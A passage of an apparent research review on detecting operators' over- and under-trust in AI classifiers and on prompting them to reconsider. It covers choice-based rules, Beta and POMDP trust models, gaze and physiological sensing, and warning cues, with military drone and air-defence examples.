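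Suppose staff check 80 of the tool's outputs against known answers and find that 62 were right. That is 78%, too close to the operator's 80% to say which is better. They then divide the outputs by uncertainty score, at a threshold fixed in advance. The tool was right in 54 of the 60 less uncertain cases and in 8 of the 20 more uncertain ones. With a uniform prior, there is a 97% probability that the tool's accuracy in the first group is above 80%. In the second group, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 22% to 62%. The detector can now encourage reliance in the first group and prompt the operator to question it in the second, which the overall figure could not justify.

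Staff should also estimate the operator's accuracy for each group. If the 20 uncertain images are blurred, prompting the operator to get a better image would probably help more than prompting them to overrule the tool.

When conditions change, the accuracy figures for both groups become doubtful. A sudden rise in uncertainty scores is still a good reason to stop encouraging reliance and ask for fresh labelled cases. Low scores do not justify carrying on, because a tool can be as confident about an unfamiliar vehicle as about a familiar one. If weather reports or an ally's warning indicate a change that the scores do not reflect, the detector should follow the reports or the warning.

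## Detecting misplaced trust from the operator's behaviour

Once a program has an estimate of the tool's reliability, it has to infer the operator's trust from his behaviour, such as which labels he accepts, how quickly he accepts them and what he checks first. The simplest method uses only his choices.

### The three-choice rule

Okamura and Yamada turned their definition of over-trust into a rule that a program applies each time the operator chooses between the tool and his own judgement:

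1. Flag the choice if he used the tool when he would probably have done better himself (P_man > P_auto).
2. If the present choice has a flag, look at the two choices before it.
3. If at least one of those also has a flag, signal over-trust and show a cue.

When the analyst's drone flies from desert into forest, the accuracy of an ally's classifier drops from 90% to 60%. Suppose he is right 80% of the time on his own in both places. The times he accepts the classifier's answer over the desert are not flagged, because it was more accurate than he was there. The table covers his first seven images of the forest.

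| Forest image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement he uses | Tool | Own | Tool | Own | Own | Tool | Tool |
| Flag | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cue | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The analyst gets no cue at image 1 because no flag precedes it. He gets one at image 3 because image 1 is still within the last two choices. By image 6 he has judged two images himself, so he can use the tool once more before the rule triggers a cue.

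Requiring a second flag keeps the program from interrupting the operator over a single choice. If an operator picks the tool at random for 20% of the forest images, he gets a cue on about 7% of them. If he picks it for 50%, he gets a cue on 38%, and if he picks it for 80%, he gets one on 77%. But an operator who uses the tool on exactly every third image never gets a cue.

Waiting for the second flag also delays the cue, which can come no earlier than the second poor choice. In the drone simulator, choices were about 20 seconds apart. A storm began after the sixth checkpoint, so the rule as written could have produced a cue at the eighth. Okamura and Yamada write that the first cues came at the tenth, but their results include cues at the ninth. A delay of one to three choices matters little to an analyst sorting hundreds of images. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a single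 decision in about a minute, so this rule would not have produced a cue.

At the ninth checkpoint, the program detected over-trust in between 48% and 78% of participants, depending on which type of cue their group received. These figures measure how often the rule's conditions were met, not how often participants trusted the drone too much. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada estimated that inspecting them all manually would take 550 seconds and leaving them all to the drone would take 440 seconds, so some participants may have used the drone in the storm because they were short of time.

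*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) extended the rule to under-trust by also flagging manual choices made when the tool would do better. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints while the weather changed twice. In the group that received cues and began in good weather, the program flagged over-trust on 48% of choices shortly after the weather turned bad and on 19% a little later. In the group that began in bad weather, it flagged under-trust on 24% of choices soon after the weather improved, then on 7%.

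Signs of under-trust are harder to interpret. In good weather the drone was right 88% of the time, while people inspecting manually in a preliminary test averaged 83%. Anyone a little better than average had good reason to keep inspecting manually, but the program compared everyone with the same average.

### Carrying an estimate of trust forward

The three-choice rule forgets everything older than two choices. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, instead keep a running estimate of trust, which rises when the operator sees the machine succeed and falls when he sees it fail. They use the Beta distribution, which also served above to estimate a tool's accuracy, but here it describes the operator's trust. It has two parameters, α and β, and the predicted trust is its mean:

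trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to β. Guo and Yang fit both amounts to each person. For most people, the failure amount is larger, which agrees with earlier findings that failures affect trust more than successes do.

Suppose an operator starts with α = 100 and β = 50, so his predicted trust is 67%. In Guo and Yang's illustration of their model, each success adds 20 to α and each failure adds 50 to β. One success would raise his trust to 120/170, or 71%, while one failure would lower it to 100/200, or 50%. After 36 successes and 4 failures, α is 820, β is 250 and trust is 77%. Another failure now lowers it only to 73%, because he has much more experience.

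With the same gains, trust in a tool that is right 90% of the time eventually settles at 78%. The model predicts people's ratings on a trust scale, and a person who gives a rating of 78% does not necessarily expect the tool to be right 78% of the time. A program that compared the rating directly with the tool's accuracy could therefore find 12 points of under-trust in an operator who is well calibrated.

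Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each did 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones. To predict each person's trust, they took typical starting values and gains from the other 38 people and adjusted them using that person's own ratings. When the model received a rating after each of the first 10 trials and then after every tenth trial, its predictions typically missed the person's stated trust by about 7 points out of 100. Two older models missed by 10 and 14 points, though one of these normally uses behavioural data that Guo and Yang had removed. Asking for a rating only every 25 trials raised the new model's error to 8.5 points. Extending the initial training from 10 trials to 40 reduced the error only from 7.2 to 6.8 points.

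Ten rated trials per operator is a modest demand, even for a coalition, but the model works poorly for some people. Four participants reported almost no trust throughout, and some others' trust swung widely. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also sorts people into three types by how their trust changes, and predicts the type from personal characteristics. A short questionnaire might therefore give a program a better starting point for a new operator. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates the estimate at every step of a task instead of at the end, which suits continuous work with a robot better than it suits accepting or rejecting labels.

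A bigger limitation is that Guo and Yang's model does not use the operator's behaviour. It would give the same estimate for an analyst who opens every image and one who opens none, as long as both saw the same results and gave the same ratings. It also assumes that the tool's reliability stays constant and that the operator learns at once whether each output was right, neither of which is true in many operations.

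### Estimating trust and workload together

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes a situation that changes over time and that a program can observe only indirectly. The program observes whether the operator agrees with each recommendation and how long he takes to respond, and from this behaviour it estimates whether his trust and his workload are high or low.

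The program updates its estimate of trust in two steps. First it predicts the present state from the previous estimate, allowing for the latest recommendation, whether the one before was right and how much information the display showed. Then it corrects the prediction using what the operator did:

new probability of a state ∝ probability of the behaviour in that state × predicted probability of the state

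Suppose the program predicts an 80% chance that trust is high. In the fitted model, people with high trust disagree with a recommendation 2.1% of the time, and people with low trust disagree 99.7% of the time. If the operator disagrees, the probability of high trust becomes:

0.8 × 0.021 / (0.8 × 0.021 + 0.2 × 0.997) ≈ 8%

If the operator agrees with the system just once, the model's estimate of the probability that he trusts it becomes 99.9%. "High trust" in this model therefore means little more than that the operator has just agreed. The model would class the analyst who passed along a radar label she doubted as almost certainly trusting the system.

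The workload estimate depends on response time, which averages 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in the high-workload state. The model assumes that trust affects only agreement and workload affects only response time, though Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trust and workload may influence each other. An overloaded operator who accepts a label immediately to clear a queue would appear to have high trust and low workload, when the reverse might be true.

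Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people who received advice from a robot while searching simulated buildings for gunmen. The robot was right 70% of the time. Everyone shares one model, so a new operator needs no training data. The program starts by assuming an 87% chance of high trust and a 69% chance of high workload. The response times and probabilities are specific to that game, so another task would need a new experiment. They also tested the system on 197 new people, measuring how adapting the display affected decisions and response times. Those results do not show whether the estimates of trust were correct.

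### Learning which opinion to follow

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) measures miscalibration as the reward the human-AI team could have earned minus the reward it earned, without estimating trust as a state of mind. The method uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses between options using information about the present case, receives a reward and adjusts its later choices. The bandit receives the details of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and their joint decision. It estimates the best answer and marks each opinion as one to trust if it matches that answer.

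Henrique and Santos ran three such algorithms on data from three earlier experiments, in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates, judged the risk of releasing defendants, or diagnosed bowel growths. They report that rewards rose by 10% to 38%. In the medical data, doctors with AI advice were right about 85% of the time, and the best algorithm about 96%.

Performance may well be worse in practice. A different algorithm did best on each dataset, and in the medical data the worst of the three was right only 75% of the time, below the doctors' 80% without AI. Someone setting up the system for a new operation would not know in advance which algorithm to use. The medical data contain 8,619 decisions about 504 videos, so each growth appears about 17 times. The algorithm received the right answer after each decision, so it may have partly learned to recognise cases it had already seen.

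It also needs a correct answer soon after each decision, and nobody has tried it with people making live decisions. Even if it works, it is closer to a third adviser than to a trust detector, because it can indicate that following the AI would be a mistake in a particular case, but not whether the operator is inclined to follow the AI out of trust, habit or haste.

The methods differ greatly in what they need:

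| Method | What the program uses | Data from each operator | Start with a new operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-choice rule | Choices, and both parties' accuracy | A test of unaided accuracy, then at least two choices | Average accuracy of similar operators |
| Beta model | The tool's results and some trust ratings | About 10 rated cases, then occasional ratings | Values learned from earlier users |
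| POMDP | Agreement and response time | None in advance | One model fitted to many people doing the same task |
| Contextual bandit | Case details, opinions and correct answers | None in particular, but many decisions overall | Past or simulated decisions |

The three-choice rule is probably the best place to start when an analyst is working with an ally's unfamiliar classifier. It requires only a fair idea of whether the tool or the analyst is better in the present conditions, without trust ratings or immediate results.

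### Signs of checking

Two analysts may accept the same label, one after studying the image and the other without opening it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends also recording whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions. Someone who relies heavily on a tool and rarely verifies its output may be over-relying on it, but the usual measures will not show this while the tool happens to be right.

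The most detailed evidence comes from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people recruited from two universities as they used a chatbot to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how much of it reached the participants' final work.

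People who over-relied on the chatbot tended to skip reading the task, copy and paste whole sections, and return repeatedly to its answer. Those who did not over-rely read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. Some over-reliant participants hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, then accepted the false information anyway. A program that counted every follow-up question as checking would have misclassified them. Opening an independent source is better evidence of checking, since the chatbot may repeat its error.

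These correlations are calculated over a whole session, and Liu and colleagues present them as a first step towards live detection. Their participants were told to use the chatbot and had too little time to manage without it. An intelligence analyst who copies a paragraph into a standard report may just be following the required format.

*Offloading Score* (2026) reconstructs a person's workflow from keystrokes and screenshots to measure how much of the work they handed to AI. In a user study, the score reflected changes in reliance under time pressure better than the measures it was compared with. But handing over more work can be sensible when time is short, so a high score does not prove over-trust.

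### Gaze and the body

An eye tracker can reveal checking that involves no clicks. Guo and Yang describe work by Lu and Sarter, who inferred trust from how long people's eyes rested on each point and how far their gaze moved across the display. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) links longer and more frequent fixations (pauses of the eyes on one point) to attention and trust, and movements between fixations to verification. But total looking time is ambiguous, because an analyst who stares at a label could be taking it in or doubting it. It is more useful to know whether she looked at the raw image at all before accepting the label.

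Gaze also depends on skill. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) uses eye tracking to grade people's expertise, so a program that treats brief glances as a sign of over-trust could flag the best analysts.

Physiological sensors measure the body's reactions. A heart monitor records heart rate and how much the time between beats varies, and electrodes on the fingers detect the small changes in skin conductance that sweating causes. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites an accuracy of 68% for inferring trust from heart measurements, and warns that no single signal is perfectly reliable.

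Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, analysed EEG and skin conductance recordings from 45 people who judged reports from a simulated car's obstacle sensor. The sensor was always right in some trials and right half the time in others. A program sorted one-second stretches of the recordings into "trust" and "distrust". It was right 71% of the time using the same 12 measurements for everyone, and 79% when the researchers chose the measurements separately for each person. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 55%, little better than guessing, to 100%.

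Those averages probably flatter the method, for several reasons:

- The researchers labelled every recording from the reliable trials "trust" and every one from the faulty trials "distrust", whatever that participant felt at the time.
- The reliable and faulty trials came in separate blocks. Tiredness or a gradual change in the electrodes' contact with the skin could also have distinguished them.
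- Neighbouring stretches overlapped by half, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. The program therefore often saw part of a test recording during training.
- Even the version with common measurements trained a separate classifier on each person's own data, so the study does not show that a classifier trained on some people works on others.

Suppose the better version still recognised 73% of "trust" and 83% of "distrust" in the field. A tool has failed, and over 1,000 one-second stretches the operator trusts it in 100 and distrusts it in 900. The program would detect trust in 73 of the 100 and wrongly report it in about 157 of the 900, so about two in three of its reports of trust would be wrong. Averaging over longer periods would reduce the errors but bring back the delay.

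Field conditions would also make the recordings worse. Akash and colleagues cleaned each participant's skin with alcohol, applied electrode cream, kept the room at 22–23°C and asked people to hold their hands still. They discarded data from two scalp positions because of eye movements and blinking. *PPTP* (2025), which predicts trust between people and robots, says that earlier physiological models were not robust because they relied on individual responses without a standard performance measure to compare them with.

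Physiological signals may be more useful for detecting surprise than trust. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people's pupils widened when the reward from a music recommendation differed from what they expected. A similar reaction might suggest that an analyst has noticed something odd in a tool's output, but it would not show how he interpreted it.

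### What else the signals can mean

Operators accept AI advice faster with practice, whether or not they trust it more. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people sorting simulated security alerts with AI advice. As the session went on, some participants decided faster and overruled the AI less, often calling their later decisions "obvious". Malamas and Koutras treat this as growing reliance, which is plausible, but people also get faster with any interface they use for an hour.

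Other participants kept checking and overruling the AI even after its advice improved. Malamas and Koutras attribute this to misleading advice early in the session. But they also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the early errors alone cannot explain why some participants became resistant to the AI while others came to rely on it.

Accepting a label quickly is weak evidence of over-trust, because well-calibrated analysts recognise many vehicles at a glance. Suppose a program estimates a 20% chance that an analyst over-trusts a classifier. If over-trusting analysts accept 60% of labels within two seconds and well-calibrated ones accept 40%, one quick acceptance raises the probability only to 27%. The analyst's speed on blurred images, or when the tool reports high uncertainty, is more informative, because experts usually slow down in those cases and analysts who have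 stopped checking the images do not. Exercises with planted errors can test this more directly, because the program then has a record of which labels the analyst should question.

High workload can also look like high trust, as when an analyst with 40 images waiting accepts labels she doubts. A warning that the tool is unreliable would repeat what she already knows and take up time she does not have. Giving her fewer images or adding a second analyst would help more. The length of the queue is easy to record and often explains more than her heart rate, which also responds to danger. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (2025), a study of automated driving, people given high-risk information beforehand were in a heightened physical state before the car made any errors. Soldiers under fire will also be in this state, whether or not they trust their software.

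Working in a coalition can give operators reasons other than over-trust for not checking a classifier's labels. An ally may share the labels but keep the original images secret. A slow network may make opening an image take a minute. A commander may have ordered staff to accept every label above a certain confidence. In each case the log would show no checks, and a program without data on the reason would report over-trust.

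### Choosing what to monitor

Behaviour alone is enough to detect misplaced trust when an operator makes many similar decisions, can reach the raw data, and uses a tool that is clearly better or worse than he is, and when a mistaken prompt would do little harm. Sorting drone images often meets these conditions. A program can then combine the three-choice rule with a record of whether the analyst opened the image, taking the queue and the network into account. If the result is still unclear, the program can ask him in a quiet moment whether he recognised the vehicle himself, which may be more informative than an hour of sensor data.

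Sensors add most when operators make few choices that can be observed. A crew supervising an air defence system in automatic mode may do nothing for hours, whether they are watching closely or have stopped paying attention. Eye tracking could distinguish the two. It could also have helped explain the *Vincennes* disaster by showing whether anyone looked at the airliner's altitude on the display, though not whether they took it in. The evidence for using heart rate, skin conductance or EEG to decide when to interrupt an operator is much weaker.

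Monitoring carries risks even when it works. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) found that an AI assistant that followed people's gaze targeted its help more precisely and improved their recall, but concluded that such systems need explicit governance and meaningful controls for users. A soldier may find it hard to refuse a sensor that a commander wants. Gaze data recorded to improve prompts could later be used to rank analysts by skill. Screenshots recorded to measure reliance would copy any secret material on the screen. In a coalition, one country's software could hold a detailed record of how another country's officers make decisions.

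Operators who expect the record to affect their careers also have a reason to manipulate it. An analyst can open each image and close it without looking, wait a few seconds before accepting a label, or use the tool on every third case to avoid the three-choice rule. Because these tricks take time, the real checking would get worse while the log showed careful checking. Keeping the data on the operator's own device, deleting them after the shift and barring their use in appraisals would reduce the temptation and the harm to privacy, but investigators would have less evidence after an accident.

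## Prompting the operator to reconsider

When a program calculates that an analyst probably over-trusts an ally's classifier, it can warn him, give him information about the classifier, or make him stop and think before he accepts another label. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sorts attempts to calibrate trust in much the same way, but also includes teaching people about a tool's limits in advance, which coalition staff often have no time for.

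Operators need some kind of prompt because over-trust can sustain itself. An analyst who accepts every label without opening the image never finds out that he would have done better by looking. Okamura and Yamada, who devised the three-choice rule for detecting over-trust, designed their cues to break this cycle.

### Four cues in a drone simulator

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online for their pothole inspection task. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm darkened the screen and the drone's reliability fell from 90% to 50%. An indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

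One group received no cues. The other four groups each received one kind of cue whenever the program detected over-trust:

- a red warning triangle
- a falling tone
- a speech balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea"
- a cartoon drone with expressive eyes

The cue appeared just after a participant chose the drone. Okamura and Yamada judged its effect by participants' average behaviour between the tenth and fifteenth checkpoints, all in the storm. The table gives results for the 116 people they analysed. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the inspections distinguished damaged roads from sound ones, where 0 means guessing. The drone alone scored 1.8 in good weather and 0.1 in the storm.

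| Cue | People | Manual inspection, good weather | Manual inspection, storm | d′, storm | Correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

The message worked best. People who saw it chose manual inspection 63% of the time in the storm, compared with 22% for people without cues. The group without cues did not change its behaviour significantly, despite the indicator and the dark screen. The evidence for the other cues is weaker. The groups given them inspected manually more often than they had in good weather, but not significantly more often than the group without cues did in the storm.

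The message probably helped, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which were too small to rule out chance. In the storm, people inspecting manually were right about 86% of the time and the drone was right 50% of the time. At those success rates, the groups' different rates of manual inspection alone would produce accuracy of about 58% without cues and 73% with the message, close to the actual 60% and 72%.

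A bigger worry is that Okamura and Yamada excluded 78 participants (40%) who steered the drone off the route and ran out of time. Manual inspection took about five seconds longer than automatic inspection, so people who inspected manually had less time to recover from a wrong turn. If the cues affected who finished, the comparison between groups is biased.

Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked because people could tell from the word "choice" what to reconsider. The tone had to be heard over thunder and the noise of the drone, and an operations room can be noisy too. The cartoon drone was easy to see, but 63% of its group still triggered a cue at the fifteenth checkpoint, compared with 7% of the group that saw the message.

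A written warning can also fail. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimated users' trust, mainly from whether they accepted its answers, and tested it with 15 people doing hiring, financial and legal tasks. When it detected over-trust, it displayed the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." Used alone, the warning left estimated trust unchanged in 21 of 26 cases. Unlike the drone's message, which referred to a choice the person had just made, this warning applied equally to any answer.

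Correcting the chatbot's answer looked more promising. It narrowed the gap between trust and estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, while adding an explanation did so in one of four. But each correction raised the trustworthiness score by design, so the gap could narrow without anyone becoming more careful. A sound correction is still useful, since fixing a bad output can be better than warning someone about it.

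### When the weather changes twice

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested the message against both over-trust and under-trust in the 70-person experiment where the weather changed twice. The same message appeared whether people used the drone too much or too little. The table shows how often participants inspected manually.

| Weather | Cues | First 8 checkpoints | Next 8 | Last 8 |
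|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

Among people who began in good weather, those with cues inspected manually much more often in the storm, then went back to the drone when the storm passed. But they also got cues when they inspected manually in good weather, so a program that warned only about over-trust might not bring people back to the drone in the same way.

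Among people who began in a storm, cues made no visible difference at first. By the second storm, people without cues had learned to inspect manually 63% of the time, not far below the 71% for people with cues. Cues may therefore help most just after a change the operator has not experienced before. This would suit coalition work, but the evidence is tentative because each group had only 14 to 21 people and the statistical tests compared each group with its own earlier behaviour, not with the other groups.

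### Predicting whether a cue will help

The three-choice rule depends on past mistakes and does not predict whether a cue will change the next decision. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, developed a method called Pred-RC that does. For each task, the program:

1. estimates p, the AI's chance of success
2. predicts how likely the person is to give the task to the AI, with and without a cue
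3. calculates how far each prediction is from p
4. shows the cue if it would reduce that gap by more than a set threshold.

(Fukuchi and Yamada print the inequality for the last step the other way round, but their explanation matches this version.)

In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The program predicted a 34.9% chance that the person would use the AI without a cue and a 65.7% chance with one. The cue would reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the person's chance of using it from 50.5 points to 19.7, so the program showed the cue, and the person correctly chose the AI.

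In Fukuchi and Yamada's study, the task was to read distorted letters and numbers in 60 images, and the cue was the AI's confidence. The AI read 90% of images in one style, about 60% in another and none in the remaining two. The researchers trained Pred-RC, a program that selects which cues to leave out, on records from 151 people and tested it on 52 others. People made worse choices when cues were left out at random, but the quality of their choices hardly changed when Pred-RC selected the omissions. However, the results for random omission came from the 151 people in the earlier stage, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods.

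Pred-RC also made some poor predictions. One participant saw the AI fail three times in a row and stopped using it. The AI could read the fifth image, but Pred-RC predicted a 96% chance that he would use the AI without a cue, so it gave none. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that Pred-RC had learned that people usually trusted the AI with images of that colour, and gave too little weight to the failures this participant had just seen.

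A more basic flaw is that Pred-RC is designed to match how often people use the AI to how often the AI is right, regardless of how accurate the people are. Participants were right 84% of the time when they read the images themselves. If the AI is right 60% of the time, people who use it for a random 60% of images and read the rest themselves will get about 70% right, compared with 84% if they read every image themselves. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method needs to take human ability into account. Pred-RC also needs records of many people using the same tool, which a new coalition is unlikely to have.

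### Explanations, counter-explanations and pauses

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used different prompts depending on whether a person's trust in the AI was low or high. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly funded the work. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed illnesses from lists of symptoms. Each person answered 30 questions, giving one answer to each alone and another after seeing an AI's answer and confidence. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

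When they disagreed with the AI at first, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason then tested several prompts:

- When trust was below 5, a short explanation supporting the AI's answer reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task.
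- When trust was above 8, a counter-explanation giving reasons the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%.
- When trust was above 8, making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance.
- When trust was below 5, a 10-second message claiming that the AI was thinking did not help.

Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. This favours adaptive prompts, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. People had to wait 15 seconds when they received a supporting explanation, so some of the effect may have come from the delay. The main comparisons also cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the prompts could change people's trust and therefore which people and questions were compared.

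The prompts also worked with a real language model. Among people with very low or high trust, accuracy was 68% with adaptive explanations and 58% without them.

But the program relied on people to rate their trust after every question. Asking an operator for a rating after every image would itself be a tiresome prompt. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of answers and results instead, none of their five methods scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

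High trust can also be justified. If a tool is right 98% of the time, a trust rating of 9 out of 10 may be sensible, and a counter-explanation could lead the operator to reject a correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare the operator's trust with the AI's actual reliability.

### Is higher trust better trust?

Warmsley and colleagues at HRL Laboratories tested classifiers that prompted people to take over when the classifier was likely to be wrong. They ran two rounds with eight people each. Participants had five seconds per image to decide whether to take over, and they could ignore a prompt or take over without one. Each participant used two classifiers, both right 80% of the time. One estimated its confidence from ordinary softmax probabilities, while the other used a second network trained to predict its mistakes.

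Participants reported 34% more trust in the second classifier in the first round and 52% more in the second round. Both classifiers were equally accurate, so this difference is puzzling as a measure of calibration. If trust meant only belief in the labels, participants should have trusted both equally.

The participants' behaviour is better evidence. In the first round, they let through an average of 4.75 wrong labels out of 50 with the first classifier and 2.37 with the second. They also took over unnecessarily 9.37 times with the first and 4.1 times with the second. Team accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. Participants made better choices about when to rely on the second classifier, and a classifier that correctly signals when it needs help deserves more trust as a partner even if its labels are no more accurate. Warmsley and colleagues call the higher trust a by-product and say that merely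 inflating trust could cause over-reliance later.

By contrast, the richer displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* raised the score for appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% only because they led people to follow a mostly accurate AI more often. If the AI had usually been wrong, following it more often would have lowered the score.

Accuracy stayed at 80% in the HRL trial, so the trial does not show whether people would have lowered their trust if the classifier had got worse. Both classifiers adapted their requests to the person, so the trial compares two ways of judging confidence, not adaptive prompts with fixed ones. All 16 participants were engineers or scientists with experience of AI.

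The first-round rule for adjusting when to request help is also risky. The classifier initially displayed a request when its confidence was below 50%. Each ignored request lowered that threshold by five points, and each uninvited intervention raised it by five. An over-trusting operator who ignored ten requests in a row would therefore stop receiving them. A safer program would adapt based on whether its warnings turned out to be right rather than whether the operator obeyed them.

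### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think for themselves before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this "cognitive forcing" to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to consider an alternative diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people who had to lower the carbohydrates in each meal by replacing one ingredient. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of questions. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before they saw the AI's suggestion. The other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

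When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with forcing. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing, compared with 49% for people without any AI, so forcing only partly offset the harm from the AI's wrong advice. On the whole task, including choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

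Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient to remove 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with the designs they liked less. The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it raised their score on the whole task from 2% to 11%, while the change from 3% to 6% among the others was not significant. A tired analyst may respond more like the second group.

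Writing out a reason may work better than waiting. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which students had to justify accepting or rejecting AI suggestions for their academic writing. This made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, although some gave superficial reasons and others lacked the knowledge to judge. The prompt must also include supporting evidence. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), advice that raised questions and alternatives without it slowed people down and frustrated them, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

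A prompt can also respond to a doubtful output, which avoids the difficulty of estimating the operator's trust from behaviour. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others. However, if the other models share ChatGPT's error, the light will wrongly show green.

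### When most warnings are wrong

Detecting over-trust has the same problem as detecting rare threats. Suppose 5% of an analyst's decisions show over-trust, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 1,000 decisions:

- 50 show over-trust, and the detector flags 40 of them.
- 950 do not, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- The analyst gets 135 cues, of which 40, or about 30%, are warranted.

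Such a detector may still be worthwhile. With 95 unwarranted cues for every 40 warranted ones, it does more good than harm if a warranted cue helps at least 2.4 times as much as an unwarranted one hurts. A message that takes five seconds to read would waste about eight minutes across the 95 unwarranted cues. A forced wait of 30 seconds would waste about 48 minutes and would sometimes also lead the analyst to reject a correct label.

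The simplest improvement is to watch for over-trust when it is most likely. If 30% of decisions show over-trust just after the drone flies into forest, 77% of the same detector's cues there would be warranted. Another option is to require two signs before giving a cue. If the signs were independent and each had the same error rates as the original detector, about 77% of cues would be warranted even when only 5% of decisions showed over-trust, but the detector would catch 64% of over-trust instead of 80%. In practice the signs often have a common cause. For example, an expert who recognises vehicles at a glance will accept labels quickly and open few images.

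An analyst who finds that most cues are unwarranted may reasonably start to ignore them, including the correct ones. There is little direct evidence on how quickly this habituation would happen. Participants had eight and a half minutes in the first drone experiment and took 15 minutes on average in Buçinca's study, whereas military staff might see the same message for months. There is a hint of the problem in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, where counter-explanations had a weaker effect when they always appeared. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine constant counter-explanations less closely.

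A program should therefore not repeat the same message indefinitely. If an analyst ignores two messages about the forest, the program could show him a recent image from there that the classifier got wrong, or ask for his own label before revealing the classifier's next one. If he checks the images and the classifier's labels are right, the program should raise its threshold for prompting him again.

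During an engagement, a prompt should suggest only a check that the crew can finish in time. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, so a 30-second pause would have used half of it. A message that the symbol might be wrong would not have given them a way to check. An earlier warning about the missing IFF code would have been more useful, because they would have had time to ask a neighbouring battery for help.

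### Too much correction

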